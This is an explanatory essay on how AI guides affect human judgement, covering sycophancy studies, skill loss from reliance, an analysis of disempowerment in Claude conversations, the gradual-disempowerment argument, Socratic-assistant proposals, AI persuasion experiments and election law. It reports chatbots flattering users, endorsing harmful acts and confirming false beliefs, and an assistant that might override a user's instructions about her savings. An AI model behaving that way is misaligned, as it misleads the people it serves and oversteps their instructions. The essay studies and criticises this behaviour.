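A guide can also mislead people without anyone ordering it to. After a chatbot's initial training, developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its predictions to adjust the chatbot. People often prefer an answer because it agrees with them, so the chatbot can learn to agree, which is one source of sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it made the chatbot flatter people too much.

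Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. Across the tests, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. When given 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

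The human rate behind the Reddit figure was 0% by definition because of how the researchers chose the posts, and a second group of people would have sided with some of the posters. The rates also leave out answers that neither endorsed nor criticised the user. The result did hold up when Cheng and colleagues used other human judges, including online workers. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o, are now well behind the best, so today's rates could be quite different.

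The same team ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans on how flattery affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, the flattered group rated themselves about 1 point more in the right than the criticised group, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, half of the flattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the criticised group.

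These differences combine the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism, because nobody received a neutral reply. The researchers had found that people tended to take neutral replies as approval. They also measured only intentions and letters, so we don't know who actually made up with a friend.

Participants rated the flattering version's answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again. They often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". In another of the experiments, participants who believed an AI had written a reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but it influenced them just as much. If people choose guides by how good the advice seems, they will tend to choose flattering ones, and competition will give companies a reason to make more of them.

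This is awkward for the artificial moral advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu proposed, which would apply each user's own principles. If it told the voter that her plan fitted her values, she would be pleased, and she would struggle to tell whether the advisor had compared the plan with her values or had just learned what pleases her.

The evidence about training is more mixed than the evidence about users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined a model that predicts which answers people will like. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into confirming a doubtful belief or making a personal decision for the user, and generated 32 replies to each. Choosing the reply that the model scored highest barely changed how common such answers were. Training a chatbot to score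 well on that model would therefore not have taught it to take over people's decisions, but would have done little to discourage it from doing so.

A guide can also act in ways that neither its owner nor its users want. Saeri and colleagues count AI systems that pursue unintended goals as an emerging risk. A pension assistant with that fault might move savings the voter had told it to leave alone.

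### What reliance does to skill

Even a guide that serves its users faithfully could make them worse at judging for themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths that could turn into cancer. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 examinations that doctors at four Polish centres performed *without* AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection system and the rest in the three months after. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

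The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a real loss of skill within three months would be worrying. But AI wasn't the only difference between the two periods the study compared. The centres performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. The patients may also have differed. Randomised trials have generally found that doctors detect more with AI switched on, so patients could gain overall even if the doctors' unaided skill declined. Patients would be worse off if the system broke down or missed something the doctor used to catch.

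*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) collects similar findings from other professions. Auditors who had worked mainly with support software were worse at audit tasks than auditors with similar experience who hadn't. As finance professionals came to rely on AI, they reported knowing less about their customers and being less able to work unaided, though self-reports are weak evidence. In one study, students gave better feedback on each other's work when an AI prompted them, but did significantly worse once the researchers removed it. These students may have never learned the skill, rather than lost it.

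According to Buijsman and colleagues, AI makes this worse because it rarely shows signs that it is failing. A broken shovel feels wrong in the hand, and MRI operators can see when a patient has spoiled the image by breathing at the wrong moment. But a wrong answer from an AI system usually looks like a right one, so people don't know when to stop relying on it and start thinking. If their own knowledge has also faded, they have little to judge the answer by.

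Experiments published in 2026 show how readily people accept wrong answers from a chatbot. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School gave 1,372 participants puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, compared with people who worked alone, those with access to the chatbot were about 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback helped, but many still accepted the chatbot's wrong answers.

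Relying on the chatbot was still reasonable. On those figures, people's average score would rise as long as the chatbot was right more than about 38% of the time, and good chatbots do far better than that on most puzzles. The experiments were too short to show whether years of reliance make people accept more mistakes. But they do show that having a person approve an AI's decisions is a weak safeguard if the person tends to approve whatever the AI decides.

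### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for this kind of harm in ordinary use. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Because someone's true values are seldom clear from a chat log, they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, such as when a user asks an AI to decide whether she should leave her partner and it gives a verdict.

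They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, they used AI models to read the conversations. A small model first discarded those that were plainly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of disempowerment, and looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user's regret.

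| What the AI models looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and often acted on it | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action that didn't fit her values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
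| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% |

Some users came to believe that intelligence agencies were stalking them after the chatbot treated ordinary coincidences as proof. Others sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot had written, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Usually the user proposed the false belief, the chatbot agreed emphatically, and the user built on that agreement.

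The figures are rough. Over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of people's, but the scale had only four levels, so a "moderate" case could still be rated "severe". Because severe cases are rare, a few false alarms could also inflate their number. If the model wrongly flagged just one harmless conversation in 2,000, that would account for about two-thirds of them. The figures could also be too low, since the first model missed about a tenth of the conversations that mattered, and someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never go back to tell it. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, which had some interest in low numbers, though it also let them publish unflattering ones.

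The rates are also per conversation, not per person. Severe cases are probably concentrated among a small number of people, but if they were spread evenly, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year would have roughly an even chance of at least one. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of abuse or suicidal thoughts, and disempowerment was more common in those conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider conservative for a large chatbot, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 cases a day.

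In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This may be because more people were confiding in Claude or because different people were leaving ratings, but the researchers could not tell which. Users rated conversations with this potential higher than average, and did the same when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when users showed signs of having acted or judged in ways that didn't fit their values, and often the sign was that they said they regretted it. This fits the worry that people don't notice when a guide misleads them.

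The researchers found nothing severe in well over 99% of conversations, so the study does not describe a helpless public. But the risk was greatest in conversations about people's most personal choices, and the company in the fuel-tax example wants to guide the voter in those choices.

### Losing influence without a manipulator

People could also lose control of their lives even if no guide deceived anyone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen through a long series of sensible decisions to let AI do things better. Two of them, Douglas and Duvenaud, later worked on the Claude study. Their argument has six steps:

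1. Economies, governments and cultures at present serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, the systems need people less, and people have less power to steer them.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
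5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others.
6. People could end up unable to influence what happens to them, perhaps permanently.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. A government needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it has reason to educate them and listen to them, even between elections. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to states funded by oil, which often listen less to their citizens because they don't depend on them for revenue. The economy works in a similar way. About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and they spend it on what they want. If AI did most of the work, workers' spending would no longer determine what companies produce.

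These systems might not keep each other in check. If workers lose their wages, the state can pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only move the problem, because people would then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them for taxes. They also think people would find it difficult to notice and stop the process, because companies that gained from replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, and a country that held back would fall behind its rivals.

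In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that they include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the slide, such as strikes, new parties, bans or a change in public opinion of AI. He quotes the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people can choose to walk through or not. Jedlička thinks fear of what AI might do could cause major social conflict well before AI could replace anyone.

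He is right that people rarely accept the loss of their livelihoods quietly. But resistance doesn't always succeed, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think it would become harder as governments came to need fewer soldiers and police. The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, so a government's sources of income don't fully determine how it treats its citizens. The pressure described in the argument is real, but nobody has measured its strength, and the worst outcomes require AI that can replace people in nearly every role.

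The political effect of AI guidance depends on how many people rely on it. One voter who lets software fill in her ballot has no noticeable effect on parliament, but if most voters do so, politicians have a reason to court the companies that make the software instead of the voters. The public would then have lost most of its power over the government, even if each voter were satisfied with her own assistant.

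### When a lost skill matters

Defenders of AI guidance can reply that tools have always replaced skills. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will make people forgetful, yet few people now regret the invention of writing. Calculators weakened mental arithmetic. Sharma and colleagues accept that a sailor who navigates by satellite and can no longer steer by the stars has lost a skill but no power over her life. Buijsman and colleagues say much the same of a programmer who codes less well alone but gets more done with an AI assistant.

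This reply is right about most skills, but it fails when people need the skill to check the tool. A shopper who can't do long division is safe with a calculator as long as she can see that three sandwiches don't cost £400. If she loses that rough sense of numbers too, she will pay whatever the screen shows. The voter likewise doesn't need to calculate compound interest, but she needs to know that a fund promising a guaranteed 15% a year is probably a fraud.

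Checking a tool's work is often easier than doing it. Most people can tell whether a route has brought them to the right house, even if they could not have planned it. They can keep the ability to check a route while losing the ability to plan one, so using an AI guide every day need not leave them dependent on it. The risk of dependence is greater where people can learn to check the work only by doing it. A doctor learns to recognise an unusual growth by examining thousands of patients, and she may never learn if software always points it out first.

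Not everyone has to keep every skill, since the public can rely on a smaller number of people to keep each one. But that number can fall to zero without anyone deciding that it should. If every new doctor trained with the same detection system, hospitals would eventually have no doctors whose unaided results they could compare with the system's, and might not notice if an update made it worse.

Political judgement is harder to leave to a few specialists. A voter can check whether software has voted as she would have wanted only if she has her own opinions about what matters. She forms many of them by arguing about particular taxes and candidates, and by changing her mind. If she only signed the ballot for ten elections, she might still be able to check that the software had applied the values in her file, but not whether she still held those values.

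## Can AI protect human judgement without replacing it?

An AI assistant that fills in a voter's ballots from an old file of her opinions gives her little reason to reconsider them. Some philosophers prefer AI that asks her what she thinks and why, then leaves the decision to her.

### Koralus's case against nudging by AI

*The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) starts from a dilemma. People already face more decisions than they can handle, and AI will probably add more. Those who refuse AI's help may lose their agency, because they choose badly and fall behind those who accept it. But accepting it may mean losing autonomy, because software that frames most of people's choices brings in priorities that aren't their own. Koralus calls this "autocomplete for life", a phrase he takes from Brendan McCord.

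Nudging might help the voter choosing among 400 pension funds, and Sunstein argues that nudges are unavoidable. Koralus replies that people often choose much the same way however the options are worded, and that experience weakens some of the known effects of wording. An employer needs some default, but that doesn't mean someone must design it to steer people. Many old cities likewise grew street by street without a planner, and calling that "urban planning" would stretch the term.

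Koralus's main objection concerns how societies learn. Prices and scientific conclusions mostly come from many people trying things, seeing what happens and correcting each other, not from a central planner. He thinks this ability to adapt matters more in the long run than whether today's default is the right one. For much of the 20th century, many employees in Europe and the United States could expect a pension based on their final salary, so it made sense to take what the employer offered without much thought. When the system changed, people with that habit were badly placed to plan for themselves. A default index fund could encourage the same habit, and it too might one day stop being a good choice.

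He thinks AI would make this worse because nudges could reach almost every decision and differ from person to person. People can argue in public about a soft drink warning that everyone sees, but if only the voter sees a warning, she and her neighbour have no shared experience to complain about. Every nudge also relies on some model of how the world works, and people whose choices are all presented through that model have fewer chances to discover where it is wrong. People learn what they value partly by making decisions, so the assistant could even shape the standards they use to judge it. Outsiders can also exploit central criteria, as firms already do when they tune websites to appear in ChatGPT's answers.

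Some of this evidence weakens Koralus's case for alarm. He cites Maier and colleagues, who, after correcting for journals' preference for positive results, found no evidence that nudges work. If nudges barely work, they pose little threat to autonomy. Personalising them may not help much either. Personal data hardly helped the chatbots in the *Science* experiments, and Koralus's example of personalised manipulation is the largely debunked story of Cambridge Analytica. But the worry about learning applies even to simple nudges, because if millions of people never look at their pension, few of them will notice when the default stops suiting them.

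### AI as a philosophy tutor

Koralus wants AI to work less like an advertiser and more like a good philosophy tutor. He gives the example of someone who thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. Her watch has stopped, but she looks at it at noon and it shows noon. When asked whether she knows what time it is, most people say no, and many then give up the definition. Someone else asked the question, but they changed their minds for reasons they can see for themselves.

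He calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for a question. A judgement is in equilibrium if it would survive an appropriate range of further questions, even if nobody asks them all. Suppose a hurried customer would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same after an hour's thought. A banner showing today's most popular dish makes him worry about missing out, so he orders that instead. The banner removed no options, but it led him to a choice he wouldn't stand by if he thought it over.

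The AI would need to know which questions matter on each subject. Koralus calls a set of such questions an "inquiry complex" and expects communities of truth-seekers to develop and revise these sets, as philosophers and scientists do now. Users would choose which communities to learn from. They would also own and control their assistants, keep their conversations private and be able to replace parts of the system without starting again. Koralus lists these as requirements and leaves the engineering to others.

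Letting users choose their communities protects them from a central authority, but a man who believes that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft could choose a community that shares the belief. Its questions would never challenge it, and he would reach a stable opinion that is false. Koralus requires an "appropriate" range of questions, but he accepts that nobody can finally settle what is appropriate. His design is also open to his own objection to personalised nudges, because if every assistant asks different questions, the public will find it hard to notice that some of them are slanted.

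### The Socratic assistant

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, had already proposed something similar for moral decisions. They reject machines that people would simply obey. They also criticise the moral advisor that applies a user's own principles, because the user wouldn't need to understand how it got from her principles to its advice and would have little reason to question those principles. If it broke down, she might decide no better than before she used it.

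With the proposed assistant, the user gives her own answer first and makes the final decision. In between, the assistant checks her facts, asks what she means by her terms, looks for gaps in her logic and tells her about opposing views. It might also warn her that she has slept too little to make an important decision. If a voter says that a fuel tax is unfair to poor people, the assistant could show her figures on who drives, ask what she means by "unfair", and ask whether she objects to tobacco taxes for the same reason.

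Lara and Deckers care most about making the user a better reasoner, while Koralus cares more about who controls the assistant and whether society keeps learning. They would rely on large databases and experts in ethics, and he would rely on competing communities. Lara and Deckers' design protects better against the man with the chemtrails theory, but it gives the experts more influence over everybody else.

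They also say the assistant should start without anyone's values built in, which is harder than it sounds. In their argument against moral machines, they point out that valuing consistency is itself a moral judgement, since someone who rejects it makes no logical mistake. Yet their assistant would press users to bring their moral judgements under one ultimate criterion. It would therefore try to correct users who believe, as many thoughtful people do, that happiness and respect for others both matter and that neither reduces to the other.

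According to a Nautilus interview, nobody had developed the assistant commercially, though some companies had contacted Lara about it. People can get a rough version by telling an ordinary chatbot to question them without giving a verdict.

### Questions can steer

An assistant might ask the voter whether she has considered what exhaust fumes do to children's lungs. It might also ask how a nurse in a village without a bus would get to work. Both questions are fair, but an assistant that asked only the first would push her towards supporting the tax without making any claim.

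Campaigns already use questions this way. According to WKNO's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026), the texting firm Convos advises that its bots introduce themselves in one sentence and then ask a question. A partner at Vector Political told CBS News that after 30 to 45 minutes of texting with one of the firm's agents, a woman described coming to terms with her parents' racism. She said she had never told anyone before, and that the agent had asked the right questions. Campaigns can receive full transcripts of such conversations.

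Koralus accepts that a manipulator can phrase rhetoric as questions. He answers that the assistant must itself be seeking the truth, but a user can't tell from its questions whether it is. Lara and Deckers expect their assistant to influence people more than human advice does, and suggest that giving it a personality like the user's would increase trust. A dishonest company could also match its assistant's personality to the user's, and doing so resembles the flattery that people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments mistook for objectivity.

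Questions have an advantage over verdicts because they depend less on trust in the speaker. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, compare a man who tells his friend that it is raining with one who points at the window. If she learns that the man is a liar, she loses her reason to believe what he told her, but if he pointed at the window, she has still seen the rain. They accept that a question such as "Are you *sure* you want steak?" can be a disguised assertion, and that a statement can make people think if they treat it as something to examine.

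So a user should judge an assistant by the questions it leaves out as well as the ones it asks. For the fuel tax, each campaign could write ten questions and the assistant could ask all twenty. This wouldn't make it neutral on every subject, but neither campaign could use it to hide the other's best point.

### Many people want answers

Being questioned takes effort, and the voter may just want to know which fund is cheapest. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose which to continue with. The flattering AI received 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third under an even split. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that the AI they chose gave the most objective advice, so some people want to be challenged. But a company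 that wants the most customers would build the flattering one.

Other results are less discouraging. *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) compared two chatbots meant to help instructors teach better, one that asked questions and one that gave long explanations. Users typically sent 10 messages to the questioning chatbot and 4 to the other, but neither was clearly preferred overall. Users who wanted immediate answers liked the explanations, and many people preferred one version but said they had learned more from the other. A participant quoted in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) wanted an option to see the answer, "but not from the beginning".

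AI may also help people think by asking them questions. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people spotted flawed reasoning more accurately when an AI phrased its feedback as questions than when it explained the flaw. In another experiment, by Namaziandost and Teng, a Socratic chatbot improved critical thinking more than an ordinary one did. These were exercises in reasoning and argument, and nobody knows whether years of such questioning would improve how people vote.

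A sensible assistant would probably mix the two. It can tell the voter the fees straight away and ask questions when she has to decide how much risk to take.

### Correcting beliefs through dialogue

The best evidence that talking to AI can improve beliefs comes from a study that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in *Science* in 2024. Over 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered those reasons with evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated one misleading and the rest true. Only about a quarter of the believers stopped leaning towards their theory.

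Follow-up experiments by teams that shared members with the original one found that the method also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, but largely stopped working when the AI had to argue without facts. GPT-4o also lowered belief in conspiracy theories in the 2026 experiments described earlier. The main finding has held up, though replications by unconnected researchers would strengthen the evidence.

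Koralus cites the 2024 study as an early sign that the kind of AI he wants is feasible. But the AI in that study was instructed to change people's minds and did so mainly by supplying facts. This makes the study good evidence that a chatbot can persuade people honestly, but weaker evidence that one can tutor them by asking questions.

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) tested whether chatbots could bring people's opinions closer together. In the first of two experiments, 811 Americans discussed aid to Ukraine with GPT-4o for up to six minutes. One version of the chatbot tried to move participants to the middle of a seven-point scale and reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points compared with a control chatbot. Some of the effect remained a month later, in a follow-up survey disguised as an unrelated study.

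However, the control chatbot had instructions to make people feel validated and *more* confident in their opinions. If it hardened some people's views, the comparison exaggerates the other chatbot's effect.

The second experiment, on immigration, compared GPT-4o with people who could earn a $1 bonus for persuading their partner, and with a plain list of the arguments given to both. All three reduced polarisation by roughly 10 points, with no clear difference between them. Walter measured the change from people's earlier answers, without an untreated group, and had excluded anyone who started in the middle. Some of the 10 points may therefore be movement towards the middle that would have happened anyway. The result also suggests that a list of good arguments can reduce polarisation as much as a chatbot can, if people read it.

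Moderate opinions aren't necessarily better ones. The middle of Walter's scale on Ukraine was to keep aid at its current level. If the chatbot moved someone with excellent reasons for wanting more or less aid toward that position, it would count as a success. The chatbot also led people to report a better understanding of those who disagreed with them, which is easier to defend as an improvement.

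Walter points out that partisans or foreign governments could use the same technique, and GPT-4o's success at promoting conspiracy theories supports his point. A chatbot that corrects beliefs protects people only if its operator wants them to believe what is true, so rules for operators matter as well as the chatbot's design.

### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI outright. The main ban has four parts, and a system breaks it only if all of them apply:

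1. It uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
3. It thereby causes someone to take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again with thresholds for distortion and harm.

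The campaign's secret chatbot plainly deceives the voter, but a regulator would struggle to show that she would have decided differently without it. It is also unclear whether a changed vote counts as significant harm. The Act's preamble specifically mentions harm to health and financial interests, and a fuel tax that costs her £150 a year may not be enough. The Act covers effects that nobody intended, but the word "purposefully" gives a platform room to argue that it never set out to manipulate anyone with its feed algorithm. The Act also classes systems meant to influence votes as high-risk, which will bring duties such as risk management but not a ban.

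The bans have applied since February 2025, and companies have faced fines for breaking them since August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. By late 2026, no fine for manipulation under Article 5 was widely known, so it is uncertain how courts will interpret words such as "appreciably" and "significant".

American voters have less protection. CBS News reports that most states have no law requiring campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with an AI. California is a partial exception. Since 2019 it has banned the use of an online bot to influence people's votes by misleading them about whether it is human, though the law's wording suits websites and apps better than text messages.

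State laws on AI in politics mostly concern fake pictures, video and voices. Jenkins (2026), in *State AI deepfake laws face first big test in 2026 midterm elections*, counts 31 states with election deepfake laws, which typically require certain advertisements to disclose their use of AI. These laws would usually not cover a chatbot that argues for a fuel tax by text, because it imitates nobody. According to Mondaq's *AI Restrictions In Political Ads*, federal law did not regulate political advertisements' use of AI in mid-2026, and courts had overturned laws in California and Hawaii for failing to exempt satire. Jones Walker's *You Believe What You See, And This Election Is Built Around It* (2026) reports that, of the AI-generated advertisements the Wesleyan Media Project had counted by a week before the midterms, only 27% carried any disclaimer. Some of the rest may have run where no law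 required one.

The rule for phone calls is stricter. Federal law bans most robocalls to mobile phones without consent. Associated Press' *FCC Considers Allows Political Robocalls Before Midterms, Including AI-Created* (2026) describes a request by the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to waive the ban for political calls, including those with AI-generated voices. The Federal Communications Commission was considering the request in October.

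Given the experiments on labels, a law that only required campaign bots to identify themselves would probably change little. Legislators who want to protect voters' judgement would do better to make campaigns show voters the bots' instructions and to penalise campaigns that publish false ones.

### What to delegate

Even with honest assistants and good laws, the voter has to decide what to hand over to AI. They can first ask four questions drawn from the arguments about checking, consent, values and skill. These questions are not an established standard, and nobody has tested whether people who use them decide better.

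1. Can she check the result?
2. Can she reverse it?
3. Does it turn on her values?
4. Does she need the skill to supervise the system?

If she can check and reverse the result, and the answer to the other two questions is no, she can safely hand over the whole task. If the result is hard to check or reverse, she should see the reasons and approve the decision before anything happens. She should settle any questions of value herself. If supervising the system takes skill, she should keep doing some of the work.

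| Decision | Can she check it? | Can she reverse it? | Does it turn on her values? | Does she need the skill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route to a friend's house | Yes, on arrival | Yes | Hardly | Rarely |
| Pension | Fees now, returns much later | Partly | Savings and risk do | Some of it |
| Medical treatment | Partly, with a second opinion | Often not | Often | Her doctor does |
| Vote | Only the facts behind it | Not until the next election | Yes | Yes |

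The route is the easy case because if the software is wrong, she arrives late and knows it. She may forget how to read a map, but Landes and colleagues argue that map reading is valuable only for what it gets people, whereas moral skill is valuable in itself. The answer changes if she is leading a group across a mountain in winter, where a mistake could kill someone and the phone may lose its signal.

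A person choosing a pension should divide the tasks between herself and software. The software can compare the fees of 400 funds and fill in the forms, and she can check a few of the fees. But she should decide how much to save and how much risk to take, because those choices depend on what she wants from the next 40 years. She can switch funds later but can't get back years of poor returns, so a yearly review makes sense. She also needs to know enough to recognise an obvious fraud.

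For many women with early breast cancer, removing the lump and having radiotherapy offers about the same chance of survival as removing the breast. An AI system might help read the scan, and a doctor who can still read scans can check its work. But it can't tell the patient how she would feel about more weeks of treatment or losing a breast, and she can't undo the operation. She should make that choice after somebody has explained it, and an AI assistant could help her prepare by asking good questions. If a patient arrives at hospital unconscious, the doctors have to act without her, guided by anything she said earlier.

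The vote scores worst on all four questions. She can check a claim about fuel prices, but no later event will show whether she voted correctly by her own values. She can't take the vote back, and judging politicians is how she and other citizens supervise the people who make the rules for AI. The four questions also leave out the effect on others, which matters far more for her vote than for her route. She can still use AI to find the candidates' records, hear the other side's best arguments and test her reasons. If she can't hold a pen, a machine can mark the ballot for her, as long as she tells it which candidate to choose.
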